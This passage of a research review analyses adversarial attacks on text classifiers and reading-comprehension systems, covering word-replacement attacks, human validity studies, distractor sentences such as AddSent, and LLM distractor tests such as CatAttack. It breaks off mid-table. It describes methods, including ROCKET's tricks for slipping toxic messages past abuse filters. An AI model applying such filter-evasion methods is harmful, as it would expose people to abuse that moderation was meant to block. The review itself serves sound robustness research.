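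Most attacks replace several words, and Hauser and colleagues accepted a text only if every replacement in it was acceptable. They estimated the share of acceptable texts as

Σᵢ p(i) · qⁱ

where p(i) is the share of successful attacks that replace i words and q is the share of replacements that people accept. If q is 0.24, a text with one replacement has a 24% chance of being acceptable, one with two has about 6%, and one with three has about 1%. The estimates came to around 4% for TextFooler, slightly less for PWWS, below 2% for BERT-Attack and about 1% for BAE. This is the basis for their claim that 96% to 99% of successful attacks don't preserve meaning.

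That range is less certain than the ratings it is based on, because the formula treats the replacements in a text as independent. Hauser and colleagues argue that this makes the estimate too high, since several small changes together probably bother a reader more than each would alone. But the estimate could also be too low if good replacements cluster in the same texts. For example, if a quarter of the texts contained only good replacements and the rest only bad ones, a quarter of the texts would be acceptable however many words had changed, but the formula would give a much lower figure.

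The tested version of TextFooler had a flaw in how it checked sentence similarity. After each replacement, it compared the new text with the previous version instead of the original, so small changes could add up to a large one. Always comparing with the original, at the same thresholds, lowered the attack's success rate from 85.0% to 25.0% on AG News and from 90.5% to 49.2% on Yelp. Raising the minimum similarity to 0.8 for words and 0.9 for sentences lowered it further, to 7.5% on AG News and 11.1% on Yelp.

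These figures are close to those of Morris and colleagues, although the two teams chose different thresholds. Neither set of thresholds gives the true rate. Hauser and colleagues found that people accepted some replacements with a word similarity well below 0.9, so strict thresholds discard good edits along with bad ones.

### Does the label survive if the meaning doesn't?

An edited text is a valid test of a classifier if a person would still give it the original label, even if its meaning has changed. For example, a furious review is still negative if an edit makes it complain about the soup instead of the salad. An edit can also keep the meaning but change the correct label, as replacing "why" with "wherefore" could do for a classifier that separates modern from early modern English.

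Dyrmishi and colleagues tested this with 378 participants and nine word-replacement attacks on sentiment classifiers. The texts were film and business reviews of at most 50 words. In the part of the questionnaire that measured validity, each participant saw five altered and five original texts, one at a time, and labelled them as positive or negative. Participants gave the correct label to 88.8% of the originals and 71.9% of the altered texts, but the attacks differed widely:

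| Attack | Altered texts that people labelled correctly |
|---|---|
| IGA (genetic) | 87.5% |
| Kuleshov (greedy) | 86.8% |
| TextFooler (greedy) | 85.9% |
| FGA (a faster version of the attack by Alzantot and colleagues) | 84.2% |
| PWWS (greedy) | 74.8% |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% |
| PSO (evolutionary) | 63.5% |
| BAE | 55.4% |
| CLARE (replacements from a language model) | 55.4% |

The difference from the originals wasn't statistically significant for the first four. The results for BAE and CLARE are close to the 50% that people would get by guessing. TextFooler looks much better here than in the estimate by Hauser and colleagues, mainly because the studies measured different things.

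Dyrmishi and colleagues also found no correlation between the share of words changed and validity. Images differ, because a large enough perturbation eventually destroys the picture. Limiting the number of changed words makes an edit less suspicious but apparently does little to keep the original label correct.

When people must choose between two labels, an attack can seem to preserve meaning better than it does, because a confused reader who guesses will still be right half the time. Xu and colleagues let people answer "cannot tell". On short Yelp reviews, people saw the original sentiment in 69% of TextFooler's texts and the opposite in 21%, compared with 86% and 6% for unaltered reviews. For a version of HotFlip that replaces whole words, the figures were 57% and 27%. Xu and colleagues concluded that the attacks partly "cheat" by reversing the sentiment, though their study covered only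 50 texts per attack at each level of attack strength.

### What do the 2025 and 2026 studies add?

Newer attacks have the same problem. *LBA* (2026) presents a word-replacement attack that needs only the classifier's final label. Ten volunteers labelled 50 altered reviews from each of two datasets. They gave the original label to 70.4% of the short MR reviews and 90.6% of the longer IMDB reviews. If only those reviews count as successes, the attack's success rate against BERT falls from about 94% to 66% on MR and from 89% to 80% on IMDB. These corrections are rough, and slightly too harsh because people also mislabel some unaltered reviews. Longer reviews probably keep their meaning more often because their unaltered sentences still express the opinion.

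The paper also used GPT-4o as a judge, with similar results. GPT-4o gave the original label to 61–66% of the altered MR reviews, depending on the attack, compared with 91.5% of the unaltered ones. However, the same kinds of attack also succeeded against a GPT-4o model in about 72% of attempts on MR, so a GPT-4o judge may be fooled too.

*Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) directly tests language-model judges on 529 edited reviews with human labels. The edits were meant to change what a review said about food or service. Two language models together rejected 84% of the edits that failed to do this, but also half of those that worked. Judges this strict are useful for collecting clean examples, but they would make an attack's success rate look too low.

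Human ratings can also be much worse than automatic scores suggest. In *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025), human evaluators found that only 7% of the altered texts kept their meaning, while 63% changed it and 30% made no sense. Almost all of these texts targeted an adversarially trained RoBERTa model, which may have required more drastic edits. By contrast, *PromptRobust* (2023) reports that five volunteers accepted at least 85% of altered instructions to language models, after the team had tuned the attacks to preserve meaning. Such tuning can help, although the volunteers judged instructions rather than texts for classification.

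### Does the edit have to go unnoticed?

In a study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, participants suspected computer alteration in 60.3% of the adversarial texts and 21.4% of the originals. The team regards this as a practical weakness of the attacks. Fake news and phishing messages have to persuade a person after they get past the filter, and odd wording makes them less convincing.

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, disagree that edits must be hard to notice. Someone who sends abuse through a filter wants the recipient to understand it and has no reason to hide the edit. The sender usually learns only whether the message got through, and can't make hundreds of queries. Chen and colleagues therefore prioritize fooling the filter, keeping the harmful meaning and using few queries. They treat small edits and fluent wording as secondary.

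ROCKET is a simple attack built from tricks that people already use, such as putting a space inside a word, swapping two letters or adding harmless words at the end. Its developers compared it with published attacks on BERT classifiers that revealed only their decisions. Three annotators rated, from 0 to 2, how well the altered texts kept their harmful meaning. The success rates and query counts below are for one collection of offensive tweets, and the meaning scores are for two collections of toxic messages.

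| Attack | Success rate | Queries per text | Harmful meaning kept (0–2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROCKET | 72.4% | 19 | 1.98 |
| DeepWordBug (stronger setting) | 85.4% | 22 | 1.03 |
| BERT-Attack | 56.8% | 139 | 0.35 |
| TextFooler | 10.4% | 78 | 0.87 |

The results support the argument that word replacement is a poor model of how people evade abuse filters. ROCKET isn't fully realistic either. It added 180 copies of the word "peace" to toxic messages, which is over 1,000 characters and too long for an ordinary tweet. It also succeeded on only 1.1% of messages in one collection of spam emails and 6.5% in another.

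The two sides partly agree. Chen and colleagues accept that spam and fake news work better when they read naturally, and Dyrmishi and colleagues accept that the right criteria depend on the attacker's situation. Both sides require the edited text to keep its message. Whether it must also look unedited depends on the reader. Strange wording may put off a phishing victim, but someone downloading a pirated document, an example from Morris and colleagues, knows that it has been altered and doesn't mind.

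An edit used to test a model must leave the correct answer unchanged, and people should confirm this for the task in question. The edit doesn't need to be invisible, and the tester can use the model's gradients because they have access to the model. High similarity between the original and edited texts is useful only as an automatic substitute for asking people. When the test simulates an attacker, the intended reader must understand the message, and the attack should use only the access that a real attacker would have.

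### Which success rates hold up?

The success rates of 85% to 95% for word replacement fall to about 5% to 15% under constraints that people broadly accept, so the higher rates don't show that BERT fails on texts with the same meaning. HotFlip's 2% success rate for word replacements is consistent with this drop, as Ebrahimi and colleagues used strict constraints and allowed at most two changes.

TextFooler's results hold up much better if the edited texts only have to keep their sentiment, not their full meaning. People labeled its texts correctly about 3% less often than unaltered reviews in the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, and about 20% less often in the study by Xu and colleagues. Most of its successes against sentiment classifiers are therefore probably real errors, even though many of the texts are clumsy and no longer say quite the same thing. The success rates of BAE and CLARE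 are unreliable even by this weaker standard, because people labeled their texts barely better than chance.

Edits that leave the words recognisable preserve meaning best. The hidden edits of Boucher and colleagues don't change the displayed text, so their success rates need no adjustment for changed meaning. Misspellings also preserve meaning as long as they are few. DeepWordBug scored a perfect 2.00 for preserving the meaning of fake product reviews, but only 1.03 on toxic messages at its stronger setting, where heavy misspelling can make a short message unreadable.

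## Why do inserted sentences mislead reading-comprehension systems?

Replacing words in a passage often changes the correct answer by accident. An attacker can lower that risk by adding text instead. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, tried this on systems that answer questions about a passage. Adding one sentence to each passage cut the average score of sixteen published systems from 75.4% to 36.4%, while people's scores fell much less.

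### The task and the score

The passages came from the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, which Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues presented in *SQuAD* (2016). It contains 107,785 questions about paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles. Paid workers wrote the questions and highlighted the answers, so every correct answer is a span, an unbroken stretch of the paragraph's words. The answer to "What causes precipitation to fall?" is the word "gravity". A system receives the paragraph and the question and chooses one of the paragraph's many possible spans, whereas an ordinary classifier chooses from a fixed set of labels.

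An answer can be partly right, so the usual score is F1, which measures how many words the system's answer shares with a reference answer:

precision = shared words ÷ words in the system's answer
recall = shared words ÷ words in the reference answer
F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The F1 score ignores punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the". If the reference is "monsoon trough" and the system returns "movement of the monsoon trough", precision is 2/4, recall is 2/2 and F1 is 67%. Each test question has reference answers from several people. The system's score on a question is its highest F1 against any of them, and the overall score is the average over all questions. When Jia and Liang wrote their paper, the best system scored 84.7% and people scored 91.2%.

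Jia and Liang defined adversarial accuracy as the same average after an attack has altered each example:

adversarial accuracy = average of F1(f(p′, q′), a′), where (p′, q′, a′) = A(p, q, a, f)

Here f is the system, A is the attack, and p, q and a are the paragraph, question and answer. The altered example must be valid, meaning that a person would still judge a′ to be the correct answer, and close to the original in some sense. Adversarial accuracy covers only the examples that one particular attack produces, whereas robust accuracy on images covers, at least in principle, every perturbation within a budget.

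### Why add a sentence?

The closest equivalent of a faint pixel pattern would be a paraphrase of the passage. Jia and Liang decided against it because most edits to a sentence change its meaning, and no program could paraphrase reliably enough. In the slides for their talk, they add that a passage may contain no plausible wrong answer for the system to pick, and that there are few harmless edits to try.

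An added sentence can itself supply the wrong answer. The example stays valid as long as the sentence doesn't contradict the correct answer. "Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems" puts the sentence at the end of the paragraph because readers expect a paragraph to open with its topic, and a sentence added in the middle could separate a pronoun from the thing it refers to.

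### AddSent and AddOneSent

Their main attack, AddSent, builds a sentence that resembles the question but doesn't answer it. For the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?", it works as follows:

1. It changes the question's meaning. It replaces nouns and adjectives with antonyms from WordNet, a database of word meanings, and replaces names and numbers with words that have nearby embeddings. "ABC" becomes "NBC" and "domestic" becomes "foreign".
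2. It picks a fake answer of the same type as the real one, from a list with one fake answer for each of 26 types. In this case the fake answer is "Central Park".
3. It combines the two into a statement, using about 50 grammatical rules: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Five paid workers each correct the sentence. Three others then reject any version that is ungrammatical or conflicts with the correct answer.

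The changes in the first step keep the example valid, because a statement about NBC's foreign business has no bearing on ABC's domestic business. If that step changes no words, or if the workers approve no sentence, the example stays unchanged.

This leaves up to five approved sentences per question. AddSent tries each one on the system and keeps the one that produces the worst answer, so it needs only a few queries. The AddOneSent variant picks an approved sentence at random, so it needs no queries.

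### AddAny and AddCommon

AddAny adds ten words without regard to grammar. It starts with ten random words from the 1,000 most frequent in a standard collection of English texts, then goes through the positions in random order. At each position, it tries 20 random common words and every word of the question, and keeps the one that most lowers the system's expected F1.

The expected F1 is the average F1 of the system's possible answers, weighted by the probability that the system gives each one. If a system gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9 and all its other candidates have an F1 of zero, the expected F1 is 0.9. A new word that reduces the probability to 0.7 brings the attack closer to success, although the system still returns the correct answer and its actual F1 remains 1. AddAny therefore needs the system's probabilities, as TextFooler does, while AddSent needs only its answers.

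The search makes up to six passes over the ten positions and stops as soon as the system's answer has an F1 of zero. With a ten-word question, each pass takes about 300 queries. If three passes fail, AddAny adds four more random word lists and searches them in parallel, so a difficult example can take thousands of queries.

The correct answer to the question "What city did Tesla move to in 1880?" was Prague. In Jia and Liang's example, the search for words to insert ended with "what 30 city 1880 what move city city medical move", and the system then answered "medical".

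AddCommon runs the same search but doesn't add the question's words to the candidates. For the Tesla question it found "finally back would move york hotel through then immediately later", and the system answered "york hotel". The list still contains "move", which is in the question, because it is also a common word.

### How far did the scores fall?

Jia and Liang used 1,000 random questions from SQuAD's development set. They ran all four attacks on two neural networks, Match-LSTM and BiDAF, each as a single network and as an ensemble of several. The table gives F1 in per cent.

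| System | Original | AddSent | AddOneSent | AddAny | AddCommon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match-LSTM, single | 71.4 | 27.3 | 39.0 | 7.6 | 38.9 |
| Match-LSTM, ensemble | 75.4 | 29.4 | 41.8 | 11.7 | 51.0 |
| BiDAF, single | 75.5 | 34.3 | 45.7 | 4.8 | 41.7 |
| BiDAF, ensemble | 80.0 | 34.2 | 46.9 | 2.7 | 52.6 |

The average was 31.3% under AddSent, 6.7% under AddAny and 46.1% under AddCommon. AddAny differs from AddCommon only in that its search can use words from the question, so those words account for much of its success.

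To check that they hadn't tailored AddSent to these four systems, Jia and Liang ran it on twelve others that they hadn't used while developing it, and it lowered the scores of all twelve. Systems that scored higher on the original questions did only slightly better under attack. ReasoNet's ensemble fell from 81.1% to 39.4%, while a weaker system called DCR fell from 69.3% to 37.8%. The two versions of Mnemonic Reader did best, at 46.2% and 46.6%. Jia and Liang suggest that a layer for linking distant parts of the passage helped it find more support for the correct answer, but they didn't test this.

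A logistic regression, a much simpler model than a neural network, fell from 50.4% to 23.2%. The weakness therefore isn't peculiar to neural networks.

### Did the sentences mislead people?

Jia and Liang gave each original and altered passage to three paid workers and took the majority answer. People scored 92.6% on the originals, 79.5% under AddSent and 89.2% under AddOneSent. Much of the 13.1-point drop under AddSent comes from the way it chooses its sentence.

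People make occasional mistakes on any question. AddSent shows each of up to five versions of a passage to a different group and keeps the worst result, so people have up to five chances to make a mistake. Suppose each group has a 7.4% chance of answering wrongly, whatever the added sentence says. The expected score is then 92.6% for one attempt but 0.926⁵, or 68%, for the worst of five independent attempts, even though the added sentences have misled nobody. A system doesn't have this problem, because it gives the same answer every time it reads the same text.

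Many questions had fewer than five approved sentences. Hugging Face's *Adversarial Examples for SQuAD*, the page for the released data, lists 3,560 examples for AddSent and 1,787 for AddOneSent. If both figures include the 1,000 originals, as seems likely, 787 questions had an approved sentence, with an average of about 3.3 each. On the same assumptions as before, ordinary slips alone would lower the human score to about 81%. This estimate is rough because it treats F1 as all or nothing and ignores that some questions are hard for everyone, which would make the drop smaller. Still, it is close enough to 79.5% to suggest that slips explain most of the fall.

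AddOneSent gives a fairer comparison because people and systems each get one attempt. It lowered people's score by 3.4 points and the average score of the sixteen systems by about 29 points.

The altered passages also did well on validity, the main weakness of word replacement. Jia and Liang checked 100 AddSent examples that had fooled the BiDAF ensemble and found only one in which the added sentence could pass for an answer to the question; there, AddSent had replaced "Muslim" with "Islamic". They found no such case among 100 AddAny examples. They did these checks themselves, but human performance fell only slightly under AddOneSent, which also suggests that the altered passages were valid.

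### What do the systems choose instead?

Jia and Liang's error analysis covered only questions that a system had answered exactly right before the attack. When AddSent made the system fail, its new answer came from the added sentence in 96.6% of cases. When people failed in the same situation, their new answer came from that sentence in only 27.3% of cases.

An example from Jia and Liang's slides shows how an added sentence can mislead a system by sharing more words with the question than the correct sentence does. The question is "The number of new Huguenot colonists declined after what year?" The passage says that "quite a few arrived as late as 1700; thereafter, the numbers declined". AddSent added "The number of old Acadian colonists declined after the year of 1675", and the BiDAF ensemble answered "1675". The added sentence contains four of the question's six main content words (number,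 new, Huguenot, colonists, declined and year). The sentence with the correct answer contains only "declined" in the same form, along with the plurals "Huguenots" and "numbers".

SQuAD questions are often worded differently from the sentences that answer them, because Rajpurkar and colleagues asked the workers who wrote them to use their own words and disabled copying from the paragraph. In a sample of 192 questions, a third required the reader to recognise a synonym, and 64% had a different grammatical structure from the sentence containing the answer. The sentence AddSent inserts, by contrast, is a lightly edited copy of the question, so a system that looks for the sentence most like the question will often choose it.

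Two patterns in the errors fit this explanation. Among the questions that the BiDAF ensemble still answered correctly under attack, 41.5% shared four consecutive words with the original passage, compared with 21.0% of those it got wrong. When a question shares such a phrase with the passage, the true sentence also matches the question closely. Questions of at most eight words also made up a larger share of the ensemble's successes (32.7%) than of its failures (11.8%). AddSent always changes at least one word, which removes a larger share of the overlap when the question is short.

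Neither comparison is an experiment, and questions that copy the passage may be easier in other ways. But the analysis excludes questions that the system couldn't answer in the first place. Cao, Li and colleagues later reached a similar conclusion in *TASA*, finding that other question-answering models rely mainly on matching keywords between question and passage.

The systems were also poor at detecting which words had changed. Jia and Liang examined 100 failures of the BiDAF ensemble and found a changed name in 75, an antonym in 33 and a changed number or date in 17, with some sentences containing more than one kind of change. For the question "How does Kenya curb corruption?", the inserted sentence "Tanzania is curbing corruption" led the system to answer "corruption".

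Keyword matching doesn't explain every error. In one AddCommon example, the question asked which act sets the terms for judging a person's sanity. After the words "english our programs industry religion size ran maybe leave poor" were added, the system switched from the correct act to the British Nationality Act 1981, which the original passage mentions for a different reason. None of the added words appear in the question or in the wrong answer.

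### Oversensitive or overstable?

Jia and Liang concluded from their results that image classifiers are oversensitive, changing their answer when the meaning has stayed the same, while reading systems are overstable, treating two texts as equivalent when the meaning has changed. They give the example of "Tesla moved to the city of Chicago in 1880" and "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881". A system asked where Tesla went may accept either sentence as an answer, although only the first is about Tesla.

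Systems that treat the added sentence this way may also have the opposite fault, oversensitivity. *Robust Reading Comprehension with Linguistic Constraints via Posterior Regularization (2019)* cites earlier work in which rewrites that kept the meaning also caused reading models to fail. The sanity question looks like another case of oversensitivity, since ten meaningless words changed the answer.

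The two faults can even be descriptions of the same error. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, made this point about images. Write D(x) for the model's answer to an input x and o(x) for the answer a person would give. A wrongly classified input x* can then satisfy both of these descriptions, with different starting points x₁ and x₂:

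oversensitive: D(x*) ≠ D(x₁), although o(x*) = o(x₁)
overstable: D(x*) = D(x₂), although o(x*) ≠ o(x₂)

The television example shows both oversensitivity and overstability. The system is oversensitive because the inserted sentence changes its answer but not the correct answer. It is also overstable. If the passage ended "The ABC division of Central Park handles domestic television distribution", "Central Park" would be a defensible answer, but the system still gives that answer after "ABC" is changed to "NBC" and "domestic" to "foreign".

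Which description is more useful depends on the size of the change, and the distinction is meaningless if the size is unlimited. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* gives the example of a picture of an 8. If the attacker may change it completely, any other digit that the classifier misreads as an 8 counts as a case of overstability.

Images and text differ when the size of the change is limited. Small changes rarely alter what a photograph shows, so a search among them mostly finds oversensitivity. In text, an edit as small as replacing "Tesla" with "Tadakatsu" can change the meaning, which makes it a natural way to test for overstability. Jia and Liang's contrast partly reflects which error was easy to test for in each field.

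### Image classifiers also ignore changes of meaning

If that is right, image classifiers should be overstable. Jacobsen and colleagues tested this with a network that can run backwards. Its output has as many numbers as its input, but only 1,000 of them, one per ImageNet class, determine the label. The team combined those 1,000 numbers from one image with the remaining numbers from a second image, then ran the network in reverse. The resulting picture looked like the second image but gave exactly the same 1,000 class scores as the first.

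The network was otherwise an ordinary classifier, with an error rate of 29.5% on ImageNet compared with 24.7% for ResNet-50, a standard network. The team also used gradients to produce approximate versions of the same failure in a standard ResNet-152. They didn't limit the size of these changes, however, so the results don't show how much an attacker would have to alter a given picture.

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* tested attacks that changed MNIST digits within set limits. For each image, the attack looked for the closest training image of a different digit, after small shifts and rotations, and used the difference between the two to guide the change. One 3 became a 5 after only 20 pixels changed. People saw a new digit in 55 of 100 images after an L0 attack, which limits the number of changed pixels, and in 37 after an attack with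 an L-infinity budget of 0.4.

An undefended network gave the new label to 80% of the digits that the L0 attack had successfully changed, but to only 51% of those changed within the L-infinity budget of 0.4. Five models designed to resist ordinary attacks did worse, giving the new label to 27% to 58% of the first set and 8% to 27% of the second. Another model was certified robust on at least 87% of the test digits at a budget of 0.4. It kept the original label on 96% of the attacked digits, as expected from the proof, but agreed with people on only 63%. It agreed with people on 12% of the 50 digits that one of the researchers had altered by hand.

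Budgets this large make sense only for simple images such as MNIST digits, so the figures don't carry over directly to photographs. The same work also proves, more generally, that a distance measure that always placed inputs with the same label closer together than inputs with different labels would be as hard to build as a perfect classifier, because the nearest labelled example would always give the right answer. We therefore can't expect any simple norm to separate harmless changes from meaningful ones, for images or for text.

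*Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models* (Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that changes one photograph, such as a goose, step by step towards another, such as a Scottish terrier. Each step leaves out the part of the change that lies along the gradient of the loss, because movement at right angles to the gradient barely affects the model's confidence. A small correction then makes up for any confidence lost. The final image looked like a terrier, but an ordinary ResNet-50 still classified it as a goose with high confidence.

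The largest change to any one value, measured from the real terrier photograph, averaged 0.046, or about 12/255. That is three times the usual ImageNet limit but still small. So the final image is an overstable error relative to the goose and close to a standard adversarial example relative to the terrier. The experiment also shows that the original and final images are connected, since the model's confidence in the original class averaged 96% along the straight line between them. By contrast, confidence fell to almost zero between an ordinary targeted adversarial example and a real image of the target class.

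An adversarially trained ResNet-50 had the same weakness. Its final images differed from the target photographs by as much as 0.75 at a single value, but most still looked nearly identical to them. An adversarially trained vision transformer did somewhat better because its final images kept visible traces of the starting picture.

Salvatore and colleagues suggest that both faults may have the same cause. They started with images of random noise and followed the gradient until a network assigned each image to a chosen class with over 90% confidence. For an undefended CIFAR-10 network, the resulting images varied in about 3,060 of 3,072 dimensions, while real photographs of one class varied in only 10 to 20. Nearly all the generated images looked like noise. If a class takes up so much of the space of possible images, a picture of anything else is likely to lie close to it, so a small perturbation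 is enough to move the picture into that class.

Across 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy accepted a narrower range of images, though the most robust still used about 250 dimensions. This correlation doesn't contradict the MNIST results, where the defended models were more overstable, because the two studies measured different things. A model can reject more noise and still fail to respond to a meaningful change in a real digit, particularly if it was trained to keep the original label within a budget large enough to turn one digit into another.

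Training may also explain why models ignore meaning. Jacobsen and colleagues argue that the standard loss rewards a classifier for predicting the label, but not for using more evidence than it needs. They added a single pixel to each MNIST training image, at a position that revealed the class. A ResNet trained on these images made no errors on them, but it misclassified 73.8% of test images without the pixel, although the digits were just as legible. SQuAD may encourage a similar shortcut. Its questions nearly always have an answer in the passage, so a system can score well by choosing the sentence that best matches the question, without checking that it is about the right person, place or year.

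## Do retrained and newer reading systems still fail?

An obvious remedy for AddSent is to train on its sentences, which Jia and Liang tried with BiDAF. Paying workers to correct a sentence for every training question would have cost too much, so they used the uncorrected output of AddSent's rules. They trained one copy of BiDAF on SQuAD alone and another on SQuAD plus the altered passages. On AddSent, the second copy scored 70.4% F1, compared with 34.8% for the first. On ordinary questions, it scored less than a point lower than the first.

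They then modified the attack. The new version, AddSentMod, puts the added sentence at the start of the paragraph and uses different fake answers, such as "Charles Babbage" instead of "Jeff Dean" for a person's name. The retrained copy scored 39.2%, hardly better than the ordinary copy's 34.3%. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject AddSent's stock answers. Both strategies improve accuracy in training, because the last sentence of an altered passage never contains the right answer and "Jeff Dean" is almost always wrong.

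Hints can produce the same kind of failure. In *Frustratingly Poor Performance of Reading Comprehension Models on Non-adversarial Examples*, Parikh, Sai and colleagues (2019) tested five models on RACE, a set of multiple-choice questions from English exams. They gave away the correct answer in a sentence added to each passage, but the best model's accuracy rose only from 44.1% to 44.6%. When they put such giveaways in the training data too, models reached 95% to 99% on passages with the giveaway but did little better than guessing on ordinary ones.

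### Varying the added sentence

Wang and Bansal (2018), in *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*, removed the two shortcuts from the training data. Their method, AddSentDiverse, inserts the sentence at a random position and takes the fake answer from any SQuAD answer of the same type. They trained an extended BiDAF, then among the best systems for SQuAD, on data in which 20% of the passages were altered. The table gives F1 in per cent by position of the added sentence.

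| Training data | No added sentence | End (AddSent) | Start | Random | Start, new fake answers (AddSentMod) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 84.7 | 42.5 | 41.5 | 40.5 | 42.0 |
| SQuAD + AddSent | 83.8 | 79.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 46.9 |
| SQuAD + AddSentDiverse | 83.5 | 77.0 | 77.5 | 76.0 | 77.1 |

In the middle row, moving the added sentence to the start lowered the AddSent-trained model's score by about 28 points, and changing the fake answers lowered it by another 5. Of the two shortcuts, the model had therefore relied mainly on position. Training on AddSentDiverse removed nearly all of this weakness.

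Some of the remaining errors came from antonyms, which often have similar word embeddings, so Wang and Bansal marked each word in the question or passage that had a synonym or antonym in the other. This raised the AddSent score by about two points, to 78.9%. Of the errors that remained, 64% were on questions that the model also got wrong without an added sentence.

However, all the altered passages in these tests came from AddSent's rules. The results show that a model can learn to resist sentences of this kind, but not how well it would handle AddAny's word lists or a distractor written by a person.

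### Questions with no answer

A system trained on SQuAD can assume that the answer is somewhere in the passage. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018), in *Know What You Don't Know*, made that assumption false by adding 53,775 unanswerable questions to create SQuAD 2.0. Paid workers wrote each question so that the passage contained a plausible wrong answer. For example, one passage mentions the Bald Eagle Protection Act and a 1937 treaty that it doesn't name. The question "What was the name of the 1937 treaty?" has no answer in the passage, but a system may wrongly pick the Act.

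The best of three systems scored 85.8% on the original SQuAD but 66.3% when trained and tested on SQuAD 2.0. People scored 89.5%, and a system that always declined to answer would have scored 48.9%.

The unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0 were hard partly because people wrote them. The same system scored 67.6% on the SQuAD 2.0 development set, but 89.6% when the unanswerable questions were made with AddSent's rules for altering a question. A model can apparently learn to recognize questions made by a fixed set of rules without learning to check answers in general.

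### Questions written to beat a model

*Beat the AI* (Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues, 2020) asked workers to write questions that a model would answer wrongly. Each worker wrote a question about a passage, marked the correct answer and then saw the model's answer. If the model's answer had an F1 above 40%, the model won and the worker tried again. The team collected 12,000 questions against each of three models, BiDAF, BERT and RoBERTa. The questions test whether a system depends on easy cues, though they aren't adversarial examples in the strict sense because nobody altered an existing input.

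The table compares RoBERTa's F1 before and after training on all three sets with the score of a single non-expert reader.

| Questions written against | RoBERTa, SQuAD only | RoBERTa, SQuAD + all three sets | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 64.3% | 74.1% | 78.5% |
| BERT | 43.5% | 65.1% | 76.9% |
| RoBERTa | 26.7% | 52.7% | 73.7% |

RoBERTa scored nearly as well as people on the questions that BiDAF had answered wrongly, but still scored 21 points below people on those written to fool RoBERTa itself. The human scores are somewhat inflated because the team had discarded questions that none of three other readers could answer. Training on the new questions didn't reduce RoBERTa's score on ordinary SQuAD questions, which was 86.3% before and 86.9% after.

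Part of the difficulty was specific to one trained network. The copy of RoBERTa that the workers had tried to fool scored 5.9% on the resulting questions. Retrained copies, which differed only in their random starting values and the order of the training data, averaged 26.7% on the same questions. A low score on questions chosen to defeat one copy of a model therefore overstates how badly another copy would do.

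BiDAF gained much less from the extra training. Its score on the questions written to fool it rose from 21.3% to 27.0%. The model therefore matters as well as the training data.

### The same answer to a different question

Welbl, Minervini and colleagues (2020), in *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension*, tested overstability, which they call undersensitivity, by changing the question instead of the passage. In one passage, the Spanish rename Fort Caroline "San Mateo". Asked what Fort Caroline was renamed to after the Spanish attack, BERT answered "San Mateo" with 98% probability. When "Robert Oppenheimer" replaced "Fort Caroline" in the question, BERT gave the same answer with 99% probability.

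Their attack replaces names in the question with other names of the same type, using a beam search. It succeeds only if the model becomes more confident in its old answer:

P(old answer | new question) > P(old answer | old question)

A version of BERT that was trained on SQuAD 2.0 and could decline to answer failed in this way on 54.7% of the test questions. In a sample of 100 successful attacks, 84 of the new questions did need a different answer or had no answer. Scaling the failure rate by that 84% gives roughly 46%.

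Training on unanswerable questions did help. In a smaller search, with one replacement and 32 candidate names, the attack succeeded on 70% of questions for a model trained on the original SQuAD but on 34% for one trained on SQuAD 2.0, which includes unanswerable questions.

Welbl and colleagues then added questions with randomly swapped names to the training data and labelled them unanswerable. The failure rate fell from 54.7% to 18.9%, and to 20.7% with names that weren't used in this training. F1 on AddSent rose from 66.0% to 70.3%, although the training included no added sentences. But F1 on answerable questions fell from 77.1% to 72.2%, while the score on unanswerable ones rose from 76.0% to 80.7%. The model was probably declining more questions in general, which would account for some of its improvement under attack.

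### Large language models and irrelevant text

Recent tests of large language models often use material other than SQuAD but keep AddSent's basic idea of adding text that leaves the correct answer unchanged. The best-known example, *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM* (Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025), adds short sentences to maths problems. Its method is called CatAttack, after the sentence "Interesting fact: cats sleep for most of their lives". The other two sentences selected were advice to save at least 20% of one's earnings and the question "Could the answer possibly be around 175?"

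In a test of the sentences on 225 problems, the error rate of DeepSeek R1, a model that reasons step by step before answering, rose from 1.5% to 4.5%. The error rate of a smaller model trained on R1's outputs rose from about 2.8% to 8.0%.

These are the figures behind the claim that CatAttack triples the error rate, but they count a problem as failed if any of the three sentences led to a wrong answer. The model thus has three chances to make a mistake, much like the people in the AddSent study. If R1 gets 1.5% of single attempts wrong, three independent attempts with nothing added would include at least one error

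1 − 0.985³ ≈ 4.4%

of the time. The same calculation gives about 8.2% for the smaller model. Errors tend to recur on the same hard problems, so the true figures would be lower, but chance could still explain much of the threefold increase.

The most effective single sentence doubled R1's error rate, adding about three more errors in 225 problems. It was apparently the question about 175, which suggests a wrong answer and so isn't simply irrelevant. Rajeev and colleagues state that the cat sentence more than doubles the chance of an error. But if their results list the sentences in the same order as their examples, it didn't change R1's error rate and raised the smaller model's by only about a quarter. For OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini, they report longer answers but not more errors.

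Even if these figures are accepted as reported, the damage is small compared with earlier results. *Did the Model Understand the Question? (2018)* reports that four meaningless phrases attached to questions reduced one model's accuracy from 33.5% to 3.3%, again counting the worst result. Those phrases contained words the model used as cues. Phrases without such words reduced its accuracy only to 27.1%.

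Adding documents can do far more harm than adding a stray sentence. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) presents NoisyBench, which adds several kinds of distracting text to existing tests. The table gives Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on two tests that require combining facts from several documents, and on AIME 2025, a maths competition. The "hard" distractors are those labelled HN, probably short for "hard negatives", which are texts that look relevant but don't help.

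| Test | No distractors | Random documents | Hard distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
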